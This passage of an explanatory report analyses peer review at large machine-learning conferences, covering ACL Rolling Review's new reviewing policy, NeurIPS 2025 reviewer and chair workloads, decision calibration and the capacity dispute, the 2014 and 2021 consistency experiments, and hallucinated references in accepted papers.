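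ARR considered giving every qualified author the same amount of work. Instead it lowered reviewer qualifications and assigned more reviews to authors with several submissions, while admitting that this might harm review quality. Many authors were upset, especially those who had asked for a light load on a form and received a heavy one. The form applied only to voluntary reviewing, which ARR conceded it had not made clear. It apologised for the late warning and for abrupt replies to people under stress, but it refused to reduce anyone's load because it could not find volunteers to take over. Authors could withdraw their papers and resubmit them in the next round without the usual penalty.

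No single group of authors had obviously behaved badly. ARR attributed most of the problem to the number of properly prepared papers submitted in good faith, though it later also reported outright spam. About 38% of the May papers came from authors with no available publication record, most of whom had submitted only one paper. A limit of one paper per author, like ICLR's, would therefore have removed few of these papers.

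In September, ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) ended the practice of reviewing every paper. From October, a submission is guaranteed a review only if it names a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or chair. This person may come from outside the team but must vouch that the paper is ready for a top conference, and can support at most two papers. Papers without such a person enter a lottery for the remaining capacity, and those not selected face desk rejection. ACL Rolling Review also no longer requires all authors to register as reviewers.

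The new rules also end the exemptions. Under the call for papers from ACL Rolling Review (ARR), someone who agrees to serve and then falls ill must find a qualified substitute, or ARR will reject every paper that person supports or has co-authored. This moves the job of finding emergency reviewers from the organisers to the authors, perhaps when they are least able to do it.

The number of papers that would lose the lottery depends on how many come with a reviewer. For each paper they support, contributors write up to five reviews or, if they serve as area chairs, up to eight meta-reviews. If 62% of papers had a contributor, as the May figures suggest, and every contributor did the maximum, ARR could review about 86% of submissions, and roughly six in ten of the papers in the lottery would get through. The real odds could be worse, because few people will want to write ten reviews, or better,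 if experienced researchers volunteer without a paper of their own.

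## The workload of reviewers and area chairs

Drafting authors gave NeurIPS many more reviewers in 2025, but it also had many more papers to review. If a conference receives $N$ papers, gets $k$ reviews for each and has $R$ reviewers, the average reviewer writes

$$L=\frac{kN}{R}$$

reviews. NeurIPS published $N$ and $R$ for 2024 and 2025. The best evidence for $k$ comes from papers whose reviews are public. Sharma and colleagues collected 22,313 reviews of 5,526 papers from 2025, or 4.04 each, and 16,644 reviews of 4,236 papers from 2024, or 3.93 each. Nearly all of these papers were accepted, but the 251 rejected papers in the 2025 set averaged 4.03, so rejected papers probably got about as many reviews as accepted ones.

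With four reviews per paper, the average load was

$$\frac{4\times 15{,}671}{13{,}640}\approx 4.6\ \text{in 2024}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{4\times 21{,}575}{20{,}518}\approx 4.2\ \text{in 2025}$$

By this measure, the load fell by about 8% in the year submissions surged, but it was still heavier than at some smaller conferences. *Insights from serving as one of TheWebConference 2025 Program Chairs* reports an average of 3.3 papers per reviewer at that conference. The Learning on Graphs conference assigned almost no reviewer more than three papers, and over half of its reviewers said this was a lighter load than at other conferences, according to *Evaluating the "Learning on Graphs" Conference Experience* (2023).

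Individual workloads vary widely around the average. Xu and colleagues noticed that some people in the 2024 pool received one paper or none, while the engineer Lei Mao had reviewed at least six main-track papers a year since 2021 (Mao, 2024, *NeurIPS 2024 Area Chair Experience*). The NeurIPS 2025 reviewer guidelines did not include an expected number of papers per reviewer.

### Fewer chairs per paper

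In 2025, the number of reviewers grew faster than the number of papers, but the number of people overseeing the reviewers did not. The table's 2024 figures come from NeurIPS's fact sheet, and its 2025 figures come from the program chairs.

| Main track | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 15,671 | 21,575 | +38% |
| Reviewers | 13,640 | 20,518 | +50% |
| Area chairs | 1,393 | 1,663 | +19% |
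| Senior area chairs | 195 | 199 | +2% |
| Reviews per reviewer, at four per paper | 4.6 | 4.2 | −8% |
| Submissions per area chair | 11.2 | 13.0 | +15% |
| Submissions per senior area chair | 80 | 108 | +35% |

An area chair with 13 papers had about 52 reviews, and NeurIPS expected area chairs to read them all carefully. They also had to lead a discussion of each paper and write its meta-review. In 2025, new penalties for poor reviewing also required them to flag inadequate reviews, ask for improvements and later rate each reviewer.

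Senior area chairs had the largest increase in workload. NeurIPS asked them to read every meta-review and gave them one week to go through the recommendations with their area chairs. At ten minutes a paper, a load of 108 papers takes 18 hours, compared with 13 hours for the previous year's 80. Many papers need less than ten minutes because everyone agrees about them, but a disputed one can easily take an hour. The five program chairs then had two weeks to settle the remaining cases with 199 senior area chairs, or about 40 senior area chairs per program chair if they divided the work evenly.

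Mao, a first-time area chair in 2024, wanted to consult a senior area chair about one or two highly rated papers Mao planned to reject. The conversation never happened, and Mao's recommendations became final. This is one person's experience, but senior area chairs had a quarter fewer papers that year than in 2025.

Chairs in the Datasets and Benchmarks track had much lighter workloads. According to NeurIPS, the track had 281 area chairs and 41 senior area chairs in 2025, up from 203 and 36. Its submissions rose by only 10%, so papers per area chair fell from 9.0 to 7.1, and each senior area chair had about 49. Sharing its chairs would not have helped the main track much. If the two tracks had pooled their senior area chairs, each chair would still have had 98 papers.

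ICLR had the same problem. Between 2024 and 2025, its submissions grew by 59.8% and its reviewer pool more than doubled, but the number of area chairs grew by only 31.9%, so papers per area chair rose from 11.6 to 14.1. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that 2025 was the first year in which ICLR required authors to review, and that the requirement did not extend to area chairs. Requiring authors to review can produce thousands of reviewers at once, but far fewer authors have the experience to oversee other people's reviews.

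To keep all three loads at their 2025 levels, NeurIPS would have needed about 29,200 reviewers, 2,370 area chairs and 283 senior area chairs for the 30,709 papers of 2026. That is 42% more people in each role than in 2025.

### The higher totals in the fact sheet

The NeurIPS 2025 fact sheet gives larger numbers: 21,921 technical reviewers, 1,985 area chairs and 240 senior area chairs. It doesn't list the tracks covered, but the numbers almost certainly include the Datasets and Benchmarks track.

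| | Main track | Datasets and Benchmarks | Sum | Fact sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 20,518 | 2,680 | 23,198 | 21,921 |
| Area chairs | 1,663 | 281 | 1,944 | 1,985 |
| Senior area chairs | 199 | 41 | 240 | 240 |

The fact sheet's count of senior area chairs equals the sum for the two tracks. Its count of reviewers is 1,277 lower than the sum, which makes sense if that many people reviewed for both tracks and NeurIPS counted them once. The two tracks recruited together, so some overlap is likely. The fact sheet also lists 41 more area chairs than the sum, which is harder to explain. The datasets track had 41 senior area chairs, so NeurIPS may have counted them in both roles, or the extra area chairs may have worked on position papers.

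Across both tracks, NeurIPS 2025 had 21,921 reviewers for 23,570 submissions, or about 4.3 reviews per person at four reviews per paper. The fact sheet gives the reviewer total for both tracks on the same page as the main track's 21,575 submissions, which makes it look as if there were more reviewers than papers.

### Listed reviewers and working reviewers

The average of 4.2 assumes that everyone on the list wrote reviews, which ICLR's figures show can be misleading. ICLR counted 76,139 reviews by 18,054 reviewers for its 2026 conference, or 4.2 each. But its fact sheet lists 21,674 reviewers, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), a paper that models research and reviewing as a game. If both figures cover the same pool, one listed reviewer in six wrote no review, and dividing by the longer list would give an average of only 3.5.

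At the same rate, the working reviewers at NeurIPS 2025 wrote about five reviews each. The fall in the average since 2024 may not be real either. If 90% of the people listed in 2024 wrote reviews and 82% of those listed in 2025 did, the load was 5.1 reviews each in both years. Such a drop in the share who reviewed is plausible, because the draft brought in nominees with few publications, who are hard to match to papers by software. Some of them may have been willing to review but never received a paper.

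Reviewers also have to know the subject. The NeurIPS program chairs wrote that the existing pool might not be qualified to review some new topics, and that even experienced reviewers could struggle where a community of experts was still emerging. The datasets track chairs also found gaps in their pool. A paper on medical data, for example, needs people who understand medicine as well as people who understand datasets.

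Near the end of the reviewing period, it was too late to replace poorly matched reviewers. The day before reviews were due, NeurIPS emailed area chairs and advised them not to remove reviewers who lacked the time or expertise for a paper, according to a copy a user posted on the CSPaper forum. The email told area chairs to ask these reviewers to do their best and state a low confidence, and to look for an additional reviewer immediately. Each paper could have at most five reviews, to avoid overwhelming the authors. This policy protected the number of reviews, but some papers then needed five reviewers to get three or four informed opinions.

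### Late reviews and emergency reviewers

NeurIPS wanted at least three good reviews of every paper. Mao's papers each had four reviewers at the start in 2024, which left one to spare. Suppose that each reviewer fails to deliver with probability $f$, independently of the others. A paper with four reviewers then ends up with fewer than three reviews with probability

$$1-(1-f)^4-4f(1-f)^3$$

For the 21,575 papers of 2025, this gives:

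| Reviewers who fail to deliver ($f$) | Papers with fewer than three reviews | Emergency reviews needed | Invitations per area chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 300 | about 310 | 2 |
| 10% | about 1,130 | about 1,210 | 7 |
| 20% | about 3,900 | about 4,520 | 27 |

The last column assumes that one invitation in ten succeeds, which is Mao's rough estimate from 2024. NeurIPS did not publish $f$, but 10% is realistic. TheWebConference assigned five reviewers to each paper and received an average of 4.6 reviews. That average includes emergency reviews, so at least 8% of the reviews originally assigned never arrived.

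When the share of missing reviewers doubles from 10% to 20%, the number of emergency reviews almost quadruples, because each paper's spare reviewer covers only one missing review and papers missing two quickly become common. Area chairs have to find all the emergency reviewers, and in 2025 they had one week to do it. NeurIPS encouraged them to choose existing reviewers who had few papers, which spreads the load more evenly but asks volunteers to do more than they expected.

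Assigning more reviewers from the start would save area chairs much of this trouble. After its difficulties in 2025, the Position Paper track concluded that it should recruit and assign more reviewers than it needed (NeurIPS). If each main-track paper had five reviewers and 10% of them failed to deliver, only about 185 papers would have fewer than three reviews. But the average reviewer would receive 5.3 papers instead of 4.2, and heavier loads may cause more reviewers to drop out.

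Area chairs for ICLR 2026 also had to check references that software had flagged as possibly invented. Then someone exploited a flaw in OpenReview and leaked the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. ICLR reassigned papers to new area chairs, who had to work out from unfinished discussions what the reviewers would have concluded. It later thanked its committee, "especially area chairs", for taking on an unusually large workload.

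### Hours of work

Arbuzov and colleagues assumed that a proper review takes two hours and that each paper gets three. On those assumptions, reviewing for NeurIPS 2025 took

$$21{,}575\times 3\times 2\approx 129{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

or 65 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year. The same calculation gives 184,000 hours for 2026. The two hours are a working figure, not a measurement, and the public reviews show that papers received about four reviews, not three.

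Two hours also looks low compared with Mao's account. A well-written paper in Mao's field took about six hours to review, but such papers were rare. Confusing or error-filled papers took up to 12 hours, and a paper far outside Mao's expertise could take more than 36, because Mao had to learn the mathematics first.

| Reviews per paper | Hours per review | Total hours in 2025 | Years of full-time work | Hours per listed reviewer |
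|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 129,000 | 65 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 173,000 | 86 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 518,000 | 259 | 25 |
| 4 | 12 | 1,036,000 | 518 | 50 |

The last row is hard to believe as an average. In *The State of Peer Review in Empirical Software Engineering* (Bogner and Verdecchia, 2026), 120 surveyed researchers in that field reported writing roughly 25 to 32 reviews each in the past year. At 12 hours per review, that would be about two months or more of full-time work. Most reviewers must be faster than Mao was with difficult papers. Six hours is possible, and two to six hours per review would put the NeurIPS 2025 total between about 170,000 and 520,000 hours.

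Reviewers had five weeks, but Mao usually could not start until two weeks before the deadline. Six papers at six to 12 hours each meant 36 to 72 hours of reviewing in those two weeks, on top of a full-time job. The work took up all of Mao's free time.

These totals exclude the area chairs' work. In 2024 Mao managed to read only six or seven of 13 assigned papers during the first round. Mao later read all 13 carefully to get the meta-reviews right, and found that some highly rated papers had problems the reviewers had missed. If area chairs in 2025 had spent just two hours on each paper, including the reviews, discussion and meta-review, their work would have added another 43,000 hours, or 26 per person.

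### Reviewer fatigue

A NeurIPS reviewer's job lasted 11 weeks in 2025 and continued after they submitted their reviews. NeurIPS asked reviewers to read all the other reviews of their assigned papers and the authors' reply to each one. Each reply could be up to 10,000 characters, or about 1,600 words. If authors used the full allowance, a reviewer with four papers had more than 25,000 words of rebuttals to read, and an area chair with 13 papers had about 83,000.

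The NeurIPS program chairs noticed that some reviewers raised their scores just to end a back-and-forth with the authors, then stayed silent or remained critical in the private discussion with the area chair. The program chairs concluded that authors were arguing harder for their papers and wearing reviewers out. They did not say how often this happened, and some reviewers may have wanted to avoid an argument. The area chair has to find out whether a higher score reflects a change of mind, which is harder when the reviewer has stopped answering.

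Tired reviewers can also disengage in less visible ways. Of the datasets track's 2,680 reviewers, 155 answered a survey, and 11% of those had judged papers from the text alone, without looking at the datasets, according to NeurIPS. Reviewers who answer a survey are probably more conscientious than most. A quarter of the 851 authors who responded thought review quality needed to improve, and some complained that reviewers barely engaged with rebuttals.

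In Bogner and Verdecchia's survey, two-thirds of respondents described their reviewing load as high or very high. More than 90% said a heavy workload and competing priorities kept them from writing better reviews, by far the most common explanation. Just over half also blamed papers too far from their expertise. Most respondents were tenured academics in a neighbouring field, so the percentages may not hold for NeurIPS, which has many more junior reviewers. But their most frequent complaint about other people's reviews was that they were shallow or very short, as one would expect from reviewers short of time.

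One way to reduce the work is to cut the discussion with authors. The Position Paper track had no rebuttals in 2025, partly because NeurIPS was worried about "peer review bullying". But some of the track's reviewers still never finished their reviews, a problem that a shorter discussion does not address.

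## How papers were accepted and rejected at this scale

After the area chairs (ACs) of NeurIPS 2025 made their recommendations, the senior area chairs (SACs) and program chairs had three weeks to use them to decide on every main-track paper.

### Calibration in 2025

When reviewers disagreed with each other or with the AC, the program chairs often looked for agreement between the AC and the SAC, according to NeurIPS. Some papers that reviewers disliked were accepted because an AC argued that they were good, and the program chairs often agreed. Other papers were rejected despite high scores because an AC found serious problems after the rebuttal that the reviewers had missed, and the SAC had to check that the evidence was convincing. The program chairs also reversed a few decisions for reasons they could not share with the AC, including the 11 rejections for negligent reviewing.

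The program chairs also looked for papers whose decisions did not fit their scores. They checked many of these by hand but did not have time to check them all. They wrote that, overall, the acceptances matched the reviewers' opinions of the papers.

When an AC rejected a paper for a new reason, the authors had no chance to reply. *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (root, 2025), by a CSPaper forum user, collects complaints about the decisions. According to one complaint, an AC criticised a paper's eight test environments when the paper had only four. If that is accurate, one message from the authors would have exposed the mistake, but under the 2025 timetable only the SAC or a program chair could catch it.

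A senior area chair (SAC) can't tell from acceptance numbers alone whether an area chair (AC) is too generous. An AC with 13 papers would expect about three acceptances at the 2025 rate, but could easily have none or six by chance. Even across the 108 papers of an average SAC, chance alone could produce anything from about 18 to 35 acceptances. Someone has to compare the papers themselves, so NeurIPS suggested that SACs bring ACs together in pairs or groups to discuss their decisions. Each SAC could do this for only about ten ACs, so the program chairs had to compare standards across the whole conference.

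Ranking every paper by its average score would be much simpler, but it would be unfair to fields with harsher reviewers. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (2026) makes this case with data from ICLR. NeurIPS was similarly worried about unfashionable subjects. In its guidelines, it asked area chairs to counter biases in the reviews and warned that new approaches can't be expected to beat the best existing results immediately.

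ICLR seems to have moved closer to ranking by score as it grew. *Paper Copilot* (2025), a study of ICLR reviews from 2017 to 2025, measured how unpredictable a decision is once the paper's average score is known. It used entropy, which for a simple choice between accepting and rejecting is

$$H=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the share of papers with a given average score that get in. The entropy is 1 if half of them get in and about 0.29 if 95% do. At ICLR, it had tended to rise with the number of submissions, but in 2025 it dropped sharply, although submissions reached a record 11,672. The study concluded that ACs were relying more on average scores to cope with the volume. That saves time, but it leaves less room for rebuttals and for the reasons reviewers give. The NeurIPS program chairs described a process in which ACs had more freedom to depart from the scores.

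### Less bidding and more automatic matching

Calibration is harder when the wrong people have reviewed a paper. In 2025 the program chairs gave less weight to reviewers' bids because some reviewers had used bids to cheat.

Collusion rings, whose members bid to review each other's papers, are hard to detect because honest specialists in a small field do the same. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) found that popular detection tools could not effectively identify rings from the bids alone. In one dataset, colluders could be assigned up to 30% of the papers by other members of their ring without being detected.

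Some researchers work without an accomplice and write favourable reviews of their own papers under a fake identity. They create a profile with someone else's affiliation and publications, then sign up to review. *Identity Theft in AI Conference Peer Review* (2025) reports an investigation that found 94 reviewer and meta-reviewer profiles with fake identities. Some people created several fake profiles to improve their chances. OpenReview had verified an email address for all 94 profiles by sending a link, but clicking the link only proves that someone controls the address.

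The program chairs wrote that they "could not assume everyone was a good actor", so they relied more on OpenReview's matching software. CVPR and ACL Rolling Review had gone further and abolished bidding, according to *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024). NeurIPS kept bids as one input and warned that anyone who bid deceptively could face an ethics investigation.

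Automatic matching is also open to cheating. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching* challenges the common assumption that text comparison is robust. The software compares a submission with the reviewer's past papers, and a colluding author and reviewer can influence both. Fake accounts are another problem, because a profile with a real expert's publications will look like a good match for papers in that expert's field. Giving less weight to bids makes it harder to target a particular paper but does not remove fake reviewers from the pool.

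The extra noise that the program chairs suspected in the reviews also increased their calibration work. They did not say what kinds of noise they meant, but fewer bids can lead to worse matches between reviewers and papers. A reviewer may have published on a topic years ago and no longer follow it, or two papers may use the same vocabulary but need different expertise. Reviewers are also more likely to read a paper with interest if they chose it. NeurIPS has published no estimate of how much this protection worsened the matches.

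### The dispute over space

When decisions came out in September 2025, many people accused NeurIPS of rejecting good papers because it had no room for them. Every accepted paper needed a place at the meetings in San Diego or Mexico City. Critics said the organisers had told senior area chairs to reject papers that area chairs had already recommended for acceptance.

The best evidence for such an instruction comes from NeurIPS SACs, who would have received it. Zhong's *Position* names two, Ahmad Beirami and Atlas Wang, who objected on LinkedIn to what Zhong calls "force rejection for capacity". Zhong cites their posts as examples of a wider protest among SACs, but does not quote them or say how many papers were involved.

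The figure of 400 is less well sourced. It appears in *When Acceptance Isn't Enough*, a post by Sylvia on the CSPaper forum, which quotes an anonymous SAC as saying that about 400 papers were rejected despite the approval of reviewers and ACs. The post also attributes an estimate of 300 to 400 to another SAC, Zeynep Akata, but the two figures may not be independent. The estimate attributed to Akata begins with "We" and describes rejections still to come, so it may be quoted from a message that the organisers sent to all SACs. The post ends by advertising CSPaper's own AI reviewing tool, so its publisher has some interest in the controversy.

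Area chairs had only recommended acceptance for the papers described in Sylvia's headline as "400 accepted papers" that NeurIPS rejected. Changing some recommendations is part of calibration. The question is whether the program chairs changed these recommendations to save space.

The program chairs replied on 30 September that space had "played a negligible role compared to scientific merit". They acknowledged discussing the venue's limits with senior area chairs and monitoring the numbers closely, but by the end of calibration they had accepted comfortably fewer papers than the venue could hold. They attributed the final number to decisions about borderline papers and outliers, which they had settled by looking for agreement between area chairs and senior area chairs.

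That reply does not fully answer the critics, because if a warning about space made SACs stricter, the conference could easily have ended up below capacity as a result. The program chairs did not publish the venue's capacity, the wording of their instructions or the number of AC recommendations that changed before the final decision. Any of these would help, and the number of changed recommendations would show whether the figure of 400 is plausible.

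NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of submissions in 2025 and would have accepted 26.4% with 400 more papers. Both rates are close to the 25.8% accepted in 2024. The program chairs cited the stable rate as a sign that they had kept to the usual standards, but it shows that only if the average submission was about as good as in earlier years. A conference aiming for a particular rate would also have a stable one.

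Authors posted many examples of high-scoring papers that NeurIPS had rejected. Root's collection includes rejected papers whose reviewers had all given a 5, which means "accept", and accepted papers whose reviewers had all given a 4. In another post, *“High-Score Rejection” Controversy from an AC of NeurIPS 2025*, Root says that some ACs had complained to the program chairs about such rejections. These cases show that scores did not determine decisions, which the program chairs had already said. They don't show that NeurIPS rejected these papers for lack of space, because an AC may have found a serious flaw.

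People with a grievance are also more likely to post. *Survivors, Complainers, and Borderliners* (2025) compared scores that authors reported on Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu with the full range of scores at ICLR and ACL Rolling Review. Authors who reported a rejection had clearly higher scores than rejected authors in general, while those who reported an acceptance had typical scores for accepted papers. Readers of these forums would therefore overestimate how often high-scoring papers are rejected.

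Outsiders cannot correct for this at NeurIPS, because few authors choose to make the reviews of their rejected papers public. Paper Copilot has scores for 5,275 accepted papers from 2025 but only 251 rejected ones, about 1.5% of the papers that did not get in. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* did not repeat its ICLR audit for NeurIPS because the 2024 data had the same problem.

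The organisers probably put some pressure on SACs to limit acceptances, since named SACs complained about it and the program chairs confirmed that they had raised the issue of space. It remains unproven whether this pressure led to 400 rejections or far fewer. Even 400 would be only about two papers per SAC, so no SAC could have judged the total from personal experience.

NeurIPS openly limited the number of papers accepted to the Position Paper track, explaining that the acceptance rate of about 8% partly reflected its strategy for a pilot year. Main-track authors had no comparable explanation before decisions came out.

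### The experiments of 2014 and 2021

Long before the dispute over space, NeurIPS ran two experiments in which two committees reviewed the same papers, and found that many decisions depend on who happens to review a paper.

The 2014 program chairs, Cortes and Lawrence, randomly chose 170 of that year's 1,678 submissions to be reviewed by two independent committees. They assigned reviewers to the committees at random and divided the area chairs by hand so that both committees covered all subjects. Authors wrote a separate rebuttal for each committee, and a paper was accepted if either committee accepted it. Cortes and Lawrence recall in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that, before the results came out, Cortes predicted the committees would disagree on 25% of papers and Lawrence predicted 20%. The actual figure was 25.9%.

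The organisers repeated the test in 2021, when NeurIPS was more than five times as large. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the results. The chairs duplicated 10% of submissions and assigned each of these papers to two committees with different reviewers, ACs and SACs. The committees did not know about the experiment. Authors learned of it just before they received two sets of reviews, and had to keep it secret.

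| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,678 | 9,122 |
| Duplicated papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither committee accepted | 101 | 580 |
| Share of papers on which committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of one committee's accepted papers that the other rejected | 49% | 51% |

The 580 papers for 2021 include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews.

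A second committee would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers, which is still much better than chance. If both committees in 2021 had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35% of papers, and each would have rejected 77% of the papers the other accepted. The actual committees agreed more often about rejections, since only 15% of the papers one committee rejected were accepted by the other.

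Many of the disagreements were mild. ACs could mark a recommendation as one that might go up or down a level, and Beygelzimer and colleagues found that disagreement fell to 16% when they counted such near misses as agreement. When they showed chairs the other committee's reviews, 48% of the responses described the paper as borderline, 45% stood by the original decision, and 7% said the other committee was right. Other disagreements were more serious. One committee sometimes found a faulty proof or close earlier work that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

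The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers as spotlights or orals and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective NeurIPS would probably make more arbitrary decisions, while a less selective one would not be much more consistent. Rejecting more papers to fit the venue may therefore not make the selection more reliable.

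Rebuttals and discussion did little to increase agreement between the committees. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 before the authors responded and 0.586 at the end, a change Arbuzov and colleagues also note. Discussion may still correct mistakes in individual reviews, but it did not much reduce how strongly the outcome depended on the choice of reviewers.

In the 2021 experiment, some authors put more effort into answering the committee that had given them better scores, and for 50 papers they replied only to that committee. This may be why the committees accepted 22.7% of the duplicated papers, compared with 25.8% of the others, and it may have slightly skewed the measured disagreement between the committees.

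Beygelzimer and colleagues found no evidence that growth had made reviewing noisier, but the 2014 sample was too small to rule out a modest change. Allowing for random variation in both samples, the rate of disagreement could have fallen by as much as ten percentage points or risen by as much as about four.

NeurIPS has published no such test for 2025. The conference received more than twice as many submissions as in 2021, more ACs were new to the role, and bids counted for less, so decisions may have been noisier. If the 2021 rate still applied, a second committee would have replaced about 2,700 of the 5,290 accepted papers, nearly seven times the disputed 400. Repeating the experiment on 10% of submissions would have required roughly 8,600 extra reviews at four per paper, when ACs were already struggling to find emergency reviewers.

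More consistent decisions would not necessarily be better. As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Seven years after the 2014 conference, they counted citations to its submissions. Scores had no significant correlation with citations among accepted papers (0.05) and a weak one among rejected papers (0.22). The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Citations are a poor measure of quality, and the narrower range of scores among accepted papers makes a correlation harder to find. Still, reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at identifying the most influential ones.

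### How much a few reviews can tell

The 2014 results make it possible to estimate how informative one review is. Suppose that a score is the sum of the paper's quality, meaning the part of the judgement that all reviewers share, and an error specific to each reviewer. The reliability of a single review, $\rho_1$, is the share of the variation in scores that comes from quality. When $k$ reviewers score a paper, their errors partly cancel out, and the average has a reliability of

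$$\rho_k=\frac{k\,\rho_1}{1+(k-1)\,\rho_1}$$

This is also the correlation to expect between the average scores of two independent committees with $k$ reviewers each. In 2014 the correlation was 0.55, with at least three reviewers per paper. Taking $k=3$ and solving for $\rho_1$ gives

$$\rho_1=\frac{0.55}{3-2\times 0.55}\approx 0.29\qquad\text{and so}\qquad \rho_8=\frac{8\times 0.29}{1+7\times 0.29}\approx 0.77$$

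On this estimate, less than a third of the variation in individual scores reflects quality that reviewers agree on. The four reviews that papers typically received in 2025 would have a combined reliability of 0.62. Eight reviews per paper would raise it to 0.77, but NeurIPS would have needed about 172,600 reviews, more than eight from each listed reviewer.

The figure for eight reviews may be too optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers make independent errors. Cortes and Lawrence corrected all the 2014 scores for reviewers who tended to score high or low, and estimated that a paper's reviewers shared about half of the variation that remained. If that shared half all reflected the papers' quality, the average scores of two committees should have correlated at 0.75, well above the observed 0.55. The gap may arise because reviewers influence each other during discussion and end up making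 the same mistakes. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that the 0.55 correlation can't be used to separate shared errors from individual ones. If shared errors account for the whole gap, eight reviews would have a reliability of only about 0.65, and no number of reviews could raise it above 0.73.

Even when reviewers' errors are independent, extra reviews help some papers much more than others. The next table assumes that quality and errors are normally distributed and that a conference accepts the 24.5% of papers with the highest average scores. A paper's true rank is its position by quality among all submissions.

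| True rank of the paper | Chance with 3 reviews | With 4 reviews | With 8 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 3% | 85% | 90% | 98% |
| Top 10% | 65% | 70% | 81% |
| Top 24.5% (the acceptance line) | 40% | 41% | 43% |
| Middle of all submissions | 15% | 13% | 8% |

A paper whose quality is exactly at the acceptance cutoff has roughly a 40% chance of getting in, however many reviews it gets. The chance is below half because many weaker papers get lucky scores, which raises the average score needed for acceptance. Doubling the number of reviews mainly helps papers well above the cutoff and keeps out those well below it.

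Reviews are also poor at choosing between papers close to the acceptance line. With three reviews each, a paper at the top-20% mark gets a higher average score than one at the top-30% mark only about 60% of the time, and with eight reviews each, 66%. In 2025 more than 2,100 submissions lay between those two marks. If the program chairs did have to remove 400 papers near the line, the scores would have given them little basis for choosing which ones.

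The choice among such papers therefore depends on the ACs, whom NeurIPS asked to take a decisive stand. An AC who reads a paper carefully may notice something the scores do not reflect, but the 2021 committees also had ACs and SACs and still disagreed on almost a quarter of papers. Authors that year were no better at predicting the result, giving their own papers a median 70% chance of acceptance, nearly three times the actual rate. When co-authors ranked their joint papers, they disagreed in about a third of cases.

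## Fabricated citations and AI-written reviews

Critics have also blamed overloaded reviewers for citations of nonexistent papers and for reviews written by LLMs. Overload may stop reviewers from noticing a fabricated citation, but it cannot make authors include one. The link to AI-written reviews is more direct, since a reviewer with five papers and too little time can get a full report from an LLM within minutes.

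### False references in accepted papers

In January 2026 the AI-detection company GPTZero published a list of 100 false references in NeurIPS 2025 papers. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues called them hallucinations, the usual word for things an LLM makes up, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*. They had scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted main-track papers.

GPTZero's software searches the open web and academic databases for each reference's authors, title, place of publication and link, according to Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*. It flags references that it can't find or can only partly match. A member of the company's machine-learning team then checked each flagged reference by hand. The company says the software catches 99 out of 100 flawed references but raises more false alarms,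 because some genuine archival and unpublished works are not online.

The human checkers also had to judge whether an error came from an LLM or from a careless person. They ignored misspellings, dead links and missing page numbers, but counted invented authors and titles, details merged from several real papers, and changes such as a first name guessed from an initial. Some cases are borderline. One reference on the list cites a real paper but omits two authors, adds another person and names the wrong conference.

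GPTZero's report gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, and its table names 51. The share of scanned papers is about 1% either way:

$$\frac{51}{4{,}841}\approx 1.05\%\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{53}{4{,}841}\approx 1.09\%$$

At that rate, about five of the 449 papers GPTZero did not scan would also have false references. Of the 51 papers in the table, 22 have one false reference and 25 have two. The other four have 28 in total, 13 of them in one paper.

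Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by their most prominent error.

| Type of error | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | An article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" with a fake link |
| Real and invented details mixed | 27 | Real co-authors credited with a paper they never wrote |
| Working identifier that leads to an unrelated paper | 4 | A valid preprint number with the wrong title and authors |
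| Unfilled placeholder | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible but nonexistent title | 1 | A title close to a real researcher's work |

Ansari classified the false references alone and relied on GPTZero's notes, so any mistakes in those notes carry over to the classifications. The study's main finding, that every false reference combined several kinds of error, is less surprising because Ansari's procedure gave each reference both a primary and a secondary type.

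Ansari also took one or two false references as a sign of light AI use and four or more as a sign of heavy reliance. GPTZero's scan of the papers' text does not fit that reading, because it marked 22 of the 51 papers as partly or mostly AI-generated but none of the four with the most false references. People can evidently write a paper themselves and leave the bibliography to an LLM.

One of the references also appeared in an earlier preprint, and Ansari suggested that an LLM had learned it from there. But the preprint and the NeurIPS paper both present a method called NFL-BA, and the preprint looks like an earlier version, so the authors probably reused their own bibliography.

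### A higher count

GPTZero sells the software it used, and in its report it recommends the product to authors, reviewers and conference chairs. A few weeks earlier it had reported 50 false references in papers under review at ICLR 2026. Edward Tian, the company's chief executive, told Goldman that ICLR had since hired GPTZero to check submissions. The company therefore gains when the problem looks large, but it published every reference on its list, so anyone can look them up.

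Another analysis suggests that 1% is too low. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran their own checking software on the final versions of accepted papers and found that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS 2025 papers had at least two likely hallucinated references. GPTZero listed only 29 papers with two or more, which is 0.6% of those it scanned.

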